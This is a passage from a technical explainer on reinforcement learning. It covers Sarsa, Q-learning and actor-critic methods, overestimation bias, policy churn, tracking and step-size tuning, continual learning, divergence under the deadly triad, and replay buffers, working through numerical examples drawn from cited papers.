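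Both agents are right about what they are estimating. Q-learning has found the best route for an agent that never moves at random, and Sarsa has found a good one for an agent that sometimes does. If the designers gradually reduce ε to zero, both methods learn the route along the edge. Until then, the two agents behave differently under the same reward function, so knowing the rewards is not enough to predict which route an agent will take. The same difference in targets also affects how the methods respond to human interruption.

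Expected Sarsa keeps Sarsa's advantage in this task and does better than Sarsa over a wide range of step sizes. All the randomness in the task comes from the agent's own choices, and Expected Sarsa averages over them. It can therefore use a step size of 1 without harming its long-run performance, while Sarsa needs a small step size.

### Actor-critic methods

In Sarsa and Q-learning the policy is a by-product of the values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the alternative of learning the behaviour itself. An actor-critic agent does this with separate parameters for its policy, the actor, and for its value function, the critic. The critic learns by TD, and its TD error also trains the actor. With θ for the actor's parameters and β for its step size, a simple version of the rule is

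θ ← θ + βδ∇log π(a|s)

Moving the parameters in the direction of the last term makes the chosen action more likely. A positive TD error moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction.

For example, the actor at the junction might store a preference number for each action, convert these numbers into probabilities as a Boltzmann policy does, and go left 62% of the time. The critic values the junction at 1.00. The agent goes left and again finds a state worth 0.2, so the TD error is −0.8. With β at 0.1, the probability of going left drops to about 61%. A greedy agent would have switched after this one trip, but the actor needs many similar trips before it usually goes right.

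In this version the actor learns at the same step as the critic, so the experience affects behaviour the next time the agent is at the junction. But the critic's new estimate affects behaviour only through the TD errors that later train the actor. If an engineer stopped the actor's updates and let the critic keep learning, the policy would stay the same while the values kept changing.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the rule for another common design, used in the TD3 algorithm. The actor outputs a single action, such as a steering angle, and the critic estimates the value of that action. The training program calculates whether a slightly larger or smaller angle would raise the critic's estimate and adjusts the actor in that direction. The adjustment depends only on the slope of the critic's estimates, so raising them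 all by the same amount would not change it, but an error in the slope can move the action in the wrong direction. The training data come from a store of past experience, so a recent event may take some time to have any effect.

### Planning with learned values

A planner uses a model of the world to imagine what would happen after each action, then compares the results. Imagining every possible future to its end is usually impossible, so the planner stops after some number of steps and uses a learned value for whatever lies beyond. The score of an imagined sequence of k actions is

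r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ)

where the rewards are the model's predictions and v(sₖ) is the learned value of the last imagined state.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a planner that learns its model from experience and does not need to be given the rules of a game. Before each decision, MuZero runs a tree search that repeatedly follows imagined lines of play, using its current networks to predict rewards, values and promising actions. It ran 800 of these simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. Higher estimated values lead the search to try an action more often, and MuZero then picks an action with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

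At the junction, a planner with an accurate model would predict that left leads to a state worth 0.2, and it would turn right without trying left first. New values also affect a planner's choices sooner. Suppose the agent revises its estimate for a state three moves beyond the junction. A planner that looks three moves ahead uses the new estimate the next time it chooses at the junction. In a one-step Sarsa agent, the change moves back one state per trip, as in the chain of three states, so the estimate at the junction first changes on the third trip.

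MuZero is slower to turn experience into new values. It stores each game's record when the game ends and trains its networks on samples from this store, so training on a surprise halfway through a game cannot change later moves in that game. Once training has changed the networks, the next search uses them.

The search also helps to train the values. In Atari, the target for a state's value is an n-step return that ends with the value the search found for a later state. The program learns its policy by imitating the search's choices. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained program still played Atari games well with a single simulation, following the policy network alone, and that going beyond about 100 simulations helped little. In Go, longer searches continued to help. A new value estimate may affect behaviour immediately through the search, or more gradually through the policy,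 which learns from the search.

### How actions select the evidence

All these agents learn in a loop, which Sutton and Barto call generalised policy iteration. The values influence the actions, the actions determine which states and rewards the agent encounters, and those experiences change the values. Like the delivery robot that gave up the lift, the greedy agent that switched to right at the junction now gathers evidence only about right. If right is worth less than 0.92, the agent's estimate of it will eventually fall far enough for the agent to try left again. If right is worth 0.95, the agent will stay with it, even if the bad trip was a fluke and left is really worth 1.00.

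So the loop is better at correcting overestimates than underestimates, because the agent tries the actions it overrates and avoids the ones it underrates. Random exploration helps correct underestimates, but it can be slow. If every later trip to the left gives a target of 1.00, it takes five trips to raise the estimate from 0.92 past 0.95. An ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 goes left on only about one visit in twenty, so it would need about 100 visits to the junction to recover from one unlucky trip.

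In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) discuss an earlier experiment by Georg Ostrovski and two co-authors that broke the loop between an agent's choices and its training data. Ostrovski's team continued training a copy of a high-performing agent on data generated by a fixed snapshot of the same agent, so the copy's new choices did not affect its data. Despite this good start, learning became unstable and performance could collapse. Schaul and colleagues suspect that the network extrapolates wrongly from its training data. An agent that acts on its mistakes collects evidence against them, which the copy could not do.

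### Favouring actions that were overestimated by chance

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, which is called maximisation bias. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, with estimates that vary by chance around 0. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate is about 1.5 on average. In Q-learning, the bias enters the target directly through the maximum. Sarsa can have this bias too, since an ε-greedy policy usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

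Sutton and Barto use a small task to show how errors in an agent's values can change what it does. In the starting state, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state B, also with a reward of 0. B offers many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1, so going to B is always a mistake. But after a few tries, some of the actions in B have given high rewards by chance, and Q-learning uses the highest of their estimated values as the value of B. Averaged over 10,000 runs, Q-learning agents at first strongly favoured going to B. Even in the long run, with α and ε both at 0.1, they went there about 5% more often than was optimal.

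The bias arises because the same estimates both select the best action and measure its value. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and tosses a coin at each step to decide which to update. If the coin selects Q₁, the rule is

Q₁(S, A) ← Q₁(S, A) + α[R + γQ₂(S′, argmaxₐ Q₁(S′, a)) − Q₁(S, A)]

argmaxₐ Q₁(S′, a) is the action with the highest estimated value in Q₁. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, but their estimates are 0.9 and 0.1 in Q₁, and −0.2 and 0.3 in Q₂. Q-learning with Q₁ alone would use 0.9 in its target. Double Q-learning picks the same action but uses its Q₂ estimate, −0.2. This estimate is also wrong, but the chance events that raised the action's estimate in Q₁ did not affect Q₂, so such errors are not biased upwards. In the task with state B, Double Q-learning almost completely removed the harm caused by the upward bias. It doubles the memory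 required but adds no computation per step, since the agent still updates only one estimate at a time.

An inflated estimate for one action can also inflate the estimates for earlier states when the agent updates them, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that DQN, an agent that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, substantially overestimates action values in some Atari games. The paper introduces Double DQN, which selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. According to *Deep Double Q-learning*, this removes only part of the overestimation. The older copy has much the same training history as the current network, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

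### Policy churn

One update of a table can change the preferred (greedy) action in at most one state. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so an update based on a few experiences can change the preferred action in any state. In 2022, Schaul and colleagues measured these changes on 15 Atari games in two agents then widely used, Double DQN and R2D2. They took states from each agent's store of past experience and compared the preferred action before and after a single update. On average, it changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. Each Double DQN update used only 32 transitions, which are recorded steps from one state to the next.

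The researchers called this rapid change policy churn. They asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take for the preferred action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one. DQN makes around 10 million updates in training, so at this rate its preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

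Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update, so most of these changes cannot be improvements. Scores can stay high partly because many choices in these games have little effect, such as moving left or right during a fall. Small action gaps also contribute to this churn. An algorithm that widens the gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions reduced churn substantially.

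Schaul and colleagues tested possible causes of churn by removing them one at a time. Churn stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with full Monte Carlo returns, so TD learning alone can't be responsible. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear method. Their best explanation is noisy updates combined with a network in which any update can affect every state.

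Churn also helps agents explore. With ε set to 0, the Double DQN agents still learned well in many games, because the action they valued most changed often enough to make them try different things. With ε still at 0, the researchers then removed churn from the agents' behaviour by making them act on a copy of the network that was refreshed only every 120,000 frames, and performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces.

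The 2022 study left open how much churn occurs in actor-critic agents. Tang and Berseth later found churn in several of these agents, including the widely used PPO, TD3 and SAC. They also worked out that an update in one state changes the value in another roughly in proportion to the TD error multiplied by a measure of how strongly the network links the two states. In an actor-critic agent, accidental changes in the critic can distort the actor's updates, and accidental changes in the actor alter the critic's next targets. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect.

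Their remedy, CHAIN, penalizes each update for changing the network's outputs on a separate batch of experience. It reduced churn and improved scores in most of their tests. With networks four times the usual width, for example, PPO's average score on a simulated four-legged walking task rose from about 3,014 to 4,917. For TD3 and SAC, limiting churn in the actor often helped, but limiting it in the critic helped only slightly. These results are compatible with the finding that churn aids exploration, because CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it.

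Tang and Berseth also argued that less churn should help a network keep its plasticity, the ability to learn new things, which networks can lose during long training. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, which they wrote with three co-authors in 2025, pursued this idea for agents that learn continually.

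## Why the estimates keep moving in an agent that never stops learning

In a neural network, an update made in one state can move the estimate for another. A table of values doesn't have this problem, but its entries also keep moving for as long as the agent keeps learning. An entry may still be approaching the right value, or it may be moving by chance. The right value may also have changed because the agent's policy, the world, or the reward signal changed. Looking at the number alone isn't enough to tell which of these is happening, but some simple checks can distinguish them.

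### Telling the causes apart

A new agent's estimates start at arbitrary numbers and have to move toward the true values. If the target stays fixed, each update closes a fraction α of the remaining gap, so with α at 0.1 an estimate covers 90% of the distance in 22 updates. The estimate moves mostly in one direction and slows down as the gap shrinks. In states far from any reward, this movement may start late, as it did for state A in the chain of three states.

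Changing the policy changes the true value of a state. The state after the left turn, with its two actions worth 0.2 and 0.6, is worth 0.58 to the ε-greedy agent, but 0.6 to a fully greedy one and 0.4 to one that picks at random. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2009) points out that an agent that keeps improving its policy also keeps changing the value function it is trying to learn, even if its environment stays the same. An engineer can check for this cause by holding the policy fixed while the agent keeps updating its values. If the values then settle, the changing policy was probably what kept them moving.

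The robot's records can show whether the world or the reward signal has changed. If the lift has become slower, the same action in the same state now leads to different next states. If the designers have cut the reward for a parcel from 10 to 5, the next states stay the same but the reward differs. A faulty sensor can also change the reward signal, even when the reward function is unchanged. In either case, the stored values are out of date until experience corrects them. With α at 0.1, the robot's estimate for the last step before a delivery would still be about 7.4 after seven deliveries at the new reward. Estimates for earlier states would lag further behind, because their updates use the outdated estimates for later states.

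Noise doesn't move a state's value estimate in any lasting direction. Over a long stretch, the state's TD errors average out to about zero, and a smaller step size makes the estimate move less.

These checks can mislead when the state leaves out something that matters. If the robot's state doesn't include the parcel's weight, a week of slow trips with heavy parcels looks just like a change in the building.

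### Constant and shrinking step sizes

The effect of the step size is easiest to work out when a single random reward R follows the state and the episode then ends. Suppose the rewards are independent of one another and have a variance of s². The update is then

V ← (1 − α)V + αR

Each reward enters the estimate with a weight of α, and every later update multiplies that weight by 1 − α. If α is 0.1, a reward loses half its weight in about 6.6 updates.

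The estimate never settles, since each new reward moves it, but the size of its fluctuations does. The new reward is independent of the old estimate, so their variances add. In the long run,

Var(V) = (1 − α)²Var(V) + α²s²

and solving this gives

Var(V) = αs² / (2 − α)

With α at 0.1, the estimate's variance is s²/19, so its standard deviation is about 0.23s, the same as for a plain average of 19 rewards. The estimate is therefore no more reliable after ten thousand rewards than it was after a few dozen.

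| Step size α | Standard deviation of the estimate | Updates for an experience to lose half its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07s | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.23s | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.58s | 1 |

Suppose the delivery robot updates its estimate for the lift route once per trip, using the whole return, with α at 0.1. While the lift is waiting on three trips out of four, the returns have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the estimate varies around 5.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.3. It usually stays above the ramp's 4.6, but five slow trips in a row would lower it from 5.4 to about 4.5, and the robot would switch to the ramp even though nothing in the building had changed.

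Noise can also look like a trend, because successive estimates share most of their evidence. With α at 0.1, two estimates ten updates apart still have a correlation of 0.35, so an observer has to watch for much longer than ten updates before concluding that a trend is real.

A shrinking step size removes the noise, but it also makes the estimate slow to adapt. If the step size at the k-th update is 1/k, the estimate is a plain average and its variance falls to s²/k. Suppose the new tenant moves in after 200 trips and the lift route's true value drops to 3.9. With α at 0.1, the estimate falls below the ramp's 4.6 after about eight trips on average, while the plain average needs more than 200. The plain average would get there eventually, because its step sizes have an infinite sum, but it would take ten times as long if the same change came after 2,000 trips.

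### Tracking in a world that stays the same

An agent that follows a moving target in this way, never settling on a final estimate, is tracking. Tracking is obviously useful when the world changes. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that it can also beat any converging method when the world does not change.

*Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008) describes a simple example, a version of the Black and White problem with twenty states in a ring, ten black and ten white. The agent moves at random from state to state and sometimes stops to look at the colour. Its task is to predict the chance that it will see black. It has no information about its position, and its only memory is a single number w, which a logistic function converts into a probability. After each look, the agent changes w by the step size α times the error in its prediction.

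The best fixed prediction is 0.5, because half the states are black. Koop scored predictions by cross-entropy loss, which is very high for confident mistakes, and always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Tracking with the best step size cut the loss to 0.10 when the agent looked on 80% of its steps, 0.24 when it looked on half, and 0.45 when it looked on a fifth. The best step sizes were 4 or 8. Values this large can work because α acts on w and not directly on the probability. Much larger step sizes made the agent overconfident and did worse than the fixed prediction, while very small ones did about as well as the fixed prediction.

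Only the agent's position changes in this world. An agent that has just seen black is probably still among the black states, and tracking uses this fact without representing it. Tracking helps because the agent's memory is limited. With enough memory to model the ring, the agent could work out where it was likely to be. An estimate can therefore move even when the world hasn't changed, because the agent has moved to a part of the world that its memory can't distinguish from the rest.

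Koop also tried a form of forgetting in which w shrinks toward 0 at every step, whether or not the agent looks. This improved predictions when the agent rarely looked, though Koop points out that 0 happens to be the value of w for the best fixed prediction. With a rule like this, an estimate can move without new evidence.

The larger test used Go on a 5 × 5 board. Both players estimated the chance of winning from patterns of stones, and both learned by TD. The converging player trained on 250,000 games against itself before the match and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking player started each game untrained and played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position before every move. In 200 games between them, the tracking player won 62.5% when the patterns covered single points, 80.5% when they went up to 2 × 2 and 86.5% when they went up to 3 × 3. Its training took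 less than half as much computing time as the converging player's.

In one position Koop describes, the converging player put a stone in the centre because a central stone is usually valuable. The winning move was in a corner, and the tracking player found it using weights that suited that game but would have been wrong for most others.

Richer patterns widened the gap, whereas they should have narrowed it if limited memory were the whole explanation. Koop suggests that this may be peculiar to 5 × 5 Go, which the first player can always win with perfect play. The tracking player could also simulate its future easily, an advantage few agents have. A delivery robot, for example, can't make 10,000 practice trips from the lobby before deciding whether to take the lift.

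An agent can combine tracking with long-term learning. Koop reports tests by Silver on a 9 × 9 board against the weakest setting of the Go program GnuGo. A player with only long-term weights won 5% of its games, one with only short-term weights won 18%, and one with both won 32%.

### Learning the step size

The best step size in the Black and White problem depended on how often the agent looked. In some cases it can be calculated. Suppose each observation contains noise with a variance of 1, and the quantity being estimated takes a random step with a variance of σ² between observations. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give the best step size, which Sutton worked out in 1981:

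α* = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2

If the target doesn't drift, σ is 0 and so is the best step size. If the typical drift is a tenth the size of the noise, the best step size is about 0.095, and if the two are equal, it is about 0.62. But an agent rarely knows σ, and σ may itself change.

Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), which Sutton introduced in 1992, learns step sizes from experience. It applies to linear estimates and gives each weight its own step size αᵢ. It also keeps a fading record hᵢ of that weight's recent corrections. After an error δ, with xᵢ as the value of the feature, the rule is

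log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ

where θ is a small "meta" step size. If the new correction points the same way as the recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly, and αᵢ grows. If the corrections keep reversing, the weight has been chasing noise, and αᵢ shrinks.

Degris and colleagues tested this on a prediction task with 20 inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights were always 0. The other five were +1 or −1, and one of them changed sign every 20 samples. A good learner should keep the fifteen steady and let the five change. IDBD learned to do this and performed as well as a method that was given the constant weights in advance. RMSProp and Adam, two methods commonly used to train neural networks, adjust step sizes by the recent size of each weight's gradients (the raw corrections). Those sizes were similar for all the inputs, so they didn't distinguish constant weights from changing ones,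 and both methods did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with a single step size. In a second task, where the speed of the drift changed every 50,000 steps, RMSProp lowered its step size when the drift sped up, when it should have raised it, while IDBD followed the optimum.

IDBD is hard to use in practice because θ needs careful tuning. When Degris and colleagues changed the scale of the flipping weights from 0.1 to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. They tested IDBD on small linear problems with known targets, and they regard its use in deep networks as an open question. Other researchers extended IDBD to TD learning in three papers between 2015 and 2019.

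Sutton, Koop and Silver also applied IDBD, which adjusts step sizes during learning, to the Black and White problem. It had a large long-term effect on performance there, but only a small effect on a comparable problem in which the agent could converge. A tracking agent benefits from a good step size at every update, while a converging agent needs one for only a limited time.

### Problems in which the best agents never stop learning

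In standard reinforcement learning, the agent can stop learning once it has found the best policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning.

To say exactly what it means to stop, they start with a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis. For the delivery robot, this could be every policy that its table of values might produce. As the robot learns, it switches from one member of the basis to another. It has stopped learning if, after some history h, there is a member b such that

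λ(hh′) = b(hh′)

for every possible continuation h′. Here λ stands for the agent, and λ(hh′) is the set of probabilities it gives to its actions after that history. A continual learning agent never reaches such a point, whatever happens to it. The problem is continual if all the best available agents are of this kind.

By this definition, an agent can keep learning without getting better. If two routes are almost equally good, noise may keep a robot with a constant step size switching between them forever, and that robot would count as a continual learning agent. But the problem would not be continual if a robot that settled on one route could do as well as any other robot.

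The definition depends on the choice of basis. If the basis includes the whole learning robot, including its update rule, then the robot has matched a member of the basis from the start and counts as having stopped learning. In that case, a Q-learning agent is a single fixed rule that turns histories into actions, and it changes only in relation to the simpler policies it moves between. Abel and colleagues accept this consequence. They expect any definition of continual learning to need a similar reference point, and argue that in practice the available memory, computing power and network design narrow the choice.

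"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" illustrates its definition with ten grid worlds that have the same squares but different walls and rewarding locations. At each step, the current world switches to another with probability 0.001, so a world lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees which square it is on but not which world it is in. Each world has a different best policy, so no fixed policy from the basis can be optimal.

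The experiment compared two Q-learning agents, both with ε at 0.15. One kept its step size α at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned a higher average reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. The worlds differ in both their layouts and their rewards, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of adapting to new layouts from the benefit of adapting to new rewards.

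*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that the field's standard tools hinder work on this kind of problem. It objects to the focus on optimal policies, the expected sum of rewards as the main measure of success, test environments divided into episodes, and the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model, which assumes the Markov property. The convergence results for TD(0) depend on that model. Behdin and colleagues note that without it, a value function defined on the agent's own summary of its history is only an approximation, and that the usual guarantees no longer hold.

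### What changes after deployment

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change that a deployed agent may face, including the agent's own behaviour. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting certain content can change what its users like, and so change the results of its later suggestions. Changes in the policy are then hard to separate from changes in the world, because freezing the policy would not restore the users' old tastes.

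The world can also change for reasons outside the agent's control, such as the seasons, ageing hardware, market shifts or new regulations. Some of these changes are periodic and others are unpredictable.

Behdin and colleagues describe changes to the reward function under the heading of evolving goals. People usually make these changes, for example when a company's priorities shift or it updates its safety rules. The agent's values then adjust to the new rewards, with the delay described above for the cheaper parcels.

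The last source is situations that training did not cover, which a deployed agent will meet because the world is far more complex than anything it can represent. Behdin and colleagues single out rare events with very bad rewards, which an agent may treat as impossible. A constant step size makes this more likely. Suppose an action normally gives a reward of 0 but gives −100 once in a thousand tries, so that its true value is about −0.1. With α at 0.1, the first bad outcome lowers the estimate from 0 to −10. If the agent keeps taking the action, the estimate is back above −0.1 after 44 ordinary tries, and the action then looks safer than it is for most of the time until the next bad outcome.

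This list gives reasons for an agent to continue learning, so it leaves out noise and ordinary convergence to a stable value. Both can still move a deployed agent's estimates when none of the four changes has happened.

Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the effect of a changing world with a simulated pendulum that rusts. The agent applies a twisting force to a hinged rod to swing it upright and keep it there. The reward is always negative and gets closer to zero the more upright and steady the rod is. In the rusting version, friction at the hinge grows roughly with the square of time, so the agent needs more and more force, but the reward formula stays the same.

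The agent used Sarsa(λ), which combines Sarsa with eligibility traces, with α at 0.1 and λ at 0.95. It learned throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting pendulum, the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. The copies got worse as the friction increased because they had not learned to use enough force.

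The same pattern appeared across 30 runs, which Behdin and colleagues plot as curves without giving a number for the gap. The ordinary pendulum is a useful control because freezing did no harm there once the policy was good and the world stayed the same. The rusting pendulum favours continued learning because it gives a reliable reward at every step and its friction builds up gradually. The researchers add that tuning the learning rate for each problem might narrow the gap.

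## Value learning with neural networks, one step at a time

A pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so a table with one entry per state would need infinitely many entries. When there are too many states for a table, as there also are in backgammon, an agent has to store its values in a limited set of parameters that all states share, such as the weights of a neural network.

### Shared parameters

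If w stands for the parameters and v(s, w) for the value they give to state s, the TD(0) rule becomes

w ← w + α[r + γv(s′, w) − v(s, w)]∇v(s, w)

The expression in brackets is the usual TD error. The last term is the gradient, which gives how much v(s, w) would change for a small increase in each parameter. The rule therefore makes the largest changes to the parameters that most affect the estimate for s. With a table, only the entry for s affects that estimate, so the rule is the same as before.

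This is a semi-gradient rule. It takes the gradient of the current estimate but not of the target, even though the target depends on the same parameters (Anand and Precup, 2023, *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose the delivery robot computes a state's value by adding up weights: 2 if it is on the ground floor, 3 if it is beside a lift and −1 if it is in a queue. The lobby is then worth 5, the queue at the lobby lift 4, and the landing beside the goods lift on the third floor 3. The robot leaves the lobby, receives a reward of −1 and joins the queue, so with γ at 0.9 the TD error is −2.4. With α at 0.1, the ground-floor weight and the lift weight each fall by 0.24. The lobby's value drops to 4.52 and the third-floor landing's to 2.76, although the robot hasn't been to that landing.

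The update also lowered its own target from 2.6 to about 2.17, because it reduced the queue's value to 3.52. The estimate for the lobby moved by 0.48, but the TD error for the same step shrank in size only from 2.4 to 2.35. With a table of values, it would have shrunk to 2.16.

The change to the third-floor estimate is an improvement if both lifts are slow for the same reason, because the robot has then learned something about the goods lift from one wait in the lobby. If the goods lift is fast, the update has made a good estimate worse, which researchers call interference.

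In this example the designer chose the features, so anyone can work out which states are linked. A neural network learns its own features, and the links change as it trains. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) describes how training a network to generalize tends to produce overlapping internal representations, so that an update for one experience can disrupt what the network learned from others. This disruption appears in an agent's choices as policy churn. If an agent learns after deployment, a complete record of the states it has visited therefore does not show which of its values have changed.

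### Estimates that grow without limit

In the lobby, the target moved less than the estimate, so the error still shrank. Sutton and Barto's textbook has a two-state case in which the target moves more. A single parameter w gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. Moving from the first to the second brings no reward. With γ at 0.9, the TD error for this move is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

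and with α at 0.1 the update is

w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

If the agent updates only the first state, w grows by 8% each time. Starting from 1, it passes 2 after ten updates and reaches about 2,200 after a hundred. If no reward ever follows, the correct value of w is 0. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because each increase in the estimate raises the target by almost twice as much.

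Three conditions together make this possible, and removing any one of them prevents it in this example. The first is bootstrapping. If the agent waited for the actual return of 0, w would shrink by 10% at each update. The second is shared parameters. If the two states had separate entries, the first estimate would move toward 0.9 times the second and stop there.

The third condition is off-policy data. An agent that follows the policy it is evaluating must leave the second state every time it arrives there. Suppose that leaving ends the episode with no reward. The TD error for that step is −2w, the gradient is 2, and w shrinks by 40%. One update of each kind multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so w goes to 0. w grows again only if the agent updates the first state at least seven times for every update of the second, which can't happen when it learns from its own experience of following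 the policy.

In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that linear TD(λ) converges. Their proof likewise requires the method to update states as often as the policy under evaluation visits them, and it does not cover neural networks. They also constructed a nonlinear example in which the estimates diverge even with on-policy data.

Sutton and Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, shared parameters and off-policy data the deadly triad. The best-known demonstration is Baird's counterexample, which Leemon Baird published in 1995. The version in their textbook has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards. The true values are all 0, so the parameters can represent them exactly, but semi-gradient TD makes the parameters grow without limit.

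One of Baird's remedies was to use the full gradient, which also accounts for the target. In the two-state case, this makes w shrink by 6.4% per update. But the full gradient also adjusts later estimates to agree with earlier ones, when often the earlier ones should change instead, and it needs two independent samples of what happens next when events are random. Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton, Hamid Maei and others developed from 2008 onward, need only one sample. They reduce the part of the error that the available features could correct, and use a second set of parameters to estimate it. With linear features they converge even on off-policy data, but they need extra tuning and often learn more slowly than semi-gradient TD does when it works.

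A neural network can fail in much the same way as the two-state case. Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, recorded 1,000 steps of a trained agent in Pinball, where it steers a ball past obstacles. From each recording they made two training sets of about 100 items. One contained isolated single steps, so most of the states that supplied targets never received an update. The other contained linked ten-step jumps with the same target states, each of which was also the start of another jump. Training on the linked jumps produced accurate values, while training on the isolated steps diverged. The values of states without updates changed only through updates to other states, and nothing tied them to later rewards.

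### Replay buffers and target networks

DQN combines all three risky ingredients because it trains a neural network with Q-learning, which is off-policy and bootstraps. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues nevertheless got it to reach human-level scores on many Atari games. They relied on two additions that make learning less dependent on the agent's latest experience and the network's latest weights.

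The first was a replay buffer, a store of the agent's most recent experience. DQN trains on random samples from its last million steps instead of learning from each step as it happens. Successive frames of a game look nearly alike, so learning from them in order repeatedly pushes the weights in one direction. A random sample averages the corrections from different situations. The buffer also lets the agent use an experience several times and keep learning from situations it has not met recently. Panahi and colleagues point out that almost all popular off-policy methods still use this design, including the buffer size of one million.

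The second addition was a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the values in the targets. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to update it. DQN overwrites the copy with the current weights at fixed intervals. Other agents, such as SAC, move the copy slightly at every step:

w_target ← τw + (1 − τ)w_target

A typical value for τ is 0.005, so the copy takes about 138 updates to move halfway to a new set of weights.

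A target network slows the feedback between estimates and targets, but w would still diverge in the two-state case. It would approach 1.8 times the frozen copy's value and stay there until the next refresh. If refreshes came every 1,000 updates, w would grow by 80% between them, compared with a factor of more than 10³³ over 1,000 updates without the copy. A replay buffer that included steps out of the second state would help more in this example, because those steps pull w down.

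The replay buffer and the target network both have drawbacks when an agent has to learn immediately. If the world changes when a buffer of a million steps is full, then 10,000 steps later 99% of the stored experience still comes from the old world. The target network keeps supplying old values for a while even when the current network has better ones. The buffer also needs memory. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) calculate in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* that a million images of 32 by 32 pixels take up about a gigabyte.

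Panahi and colleagues tried to get the benefits of a large buffer from a much smaller one. Their method keeps the latest 10,000 steps in full and compresses older experience into linked ten-step jumps. On 12 Atari games, with ten runs per game, a buffer of 100,000 items did slightly better than the usual buffer of a million. A buffer of 20,000 items did somewhat worse than the million-item buffer overall, but at least as well in 5 of the games. To offset the poor choices in old data, the method gives extra weight to results that are better than it estimated. This makes it unsuitable for highly random environments, where such results may just be luck.

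Pleiss and colleagues accept the delay in the target network but try to avoid its worst effects. For each stored step they compute two TD errors, δ̄ using the old copy and δ using the current network. If the two have the same sign and δ is at least as large as δ̄, the step receives an alignment score of 1. Otherwise the score is approximately

|δ| / (|δ| + |δ − δ̄|)

Suppose an estimate is 5 and the old copy of the network gives a target of 8, a correction of 3. If the current network gives a target of 9, the score is 1 because the newer target is high enough to support the whole correction. If it gives 6, the score is 1/3 because the newer target supports only a third of the correction. If it gives 4, the score is 0.2 because the two targets would move the estimate in opposite directions. The program draws twice as many stored steps as it needs and trains on those with the highest scores,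 still using the old copy's targets.

This selection raised the peak score in eight of ten Atari games when added to Double DQN. The median gain was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 99%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Training took about 3% longer. Doubling the amount of data per update without selecting any of it did not help, so the selection itself seems to matter. With SAC, the selection made learning faster in five of six simulated control tasks but increased training time by 18%. The old copy comes from the same network, so both can be wrong in the same way, even when the score is high. The method also still needs a replay buffer, so it offers little to an agent that can't store its experience.

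### Learning from each step and then discarding it

In streaming learning, an agent updates after every step and stores no past experience. The original versions of TD, Sarsa and Q-learning all work this way. With deep networks, however, streaming methods usually became unstable or failed to learn, a problem that Elsayed and colleagues call the stream barrier.

They blame three main causes. Corrections from successive single steps can point in different directions, so a step size that suits one may be far too large for the next. A batch averages these differences out. The signals inside the network also shift as the agent learns and moves to new situations. Finally, observations and rewards may be on scales that don't suit the network.

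Their remedy, a family of methods called Stream-X, deals with the last two causes by rescaling observations and rewards with running averages and by applying layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard mean and spread. To learn more from each step, it uses eligibility traces for the network's weights. It also sets most of the weights, typically 90%, to zero at the start, so that an update for one input has less effect on dissimilar ones.

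The remaining cause is the occasional huge update. The first version of the paper introduced an optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) called ObGD. With z for the eligibility traces and ‖z‖₁ for the sum of their absolute values, it limits the step size to

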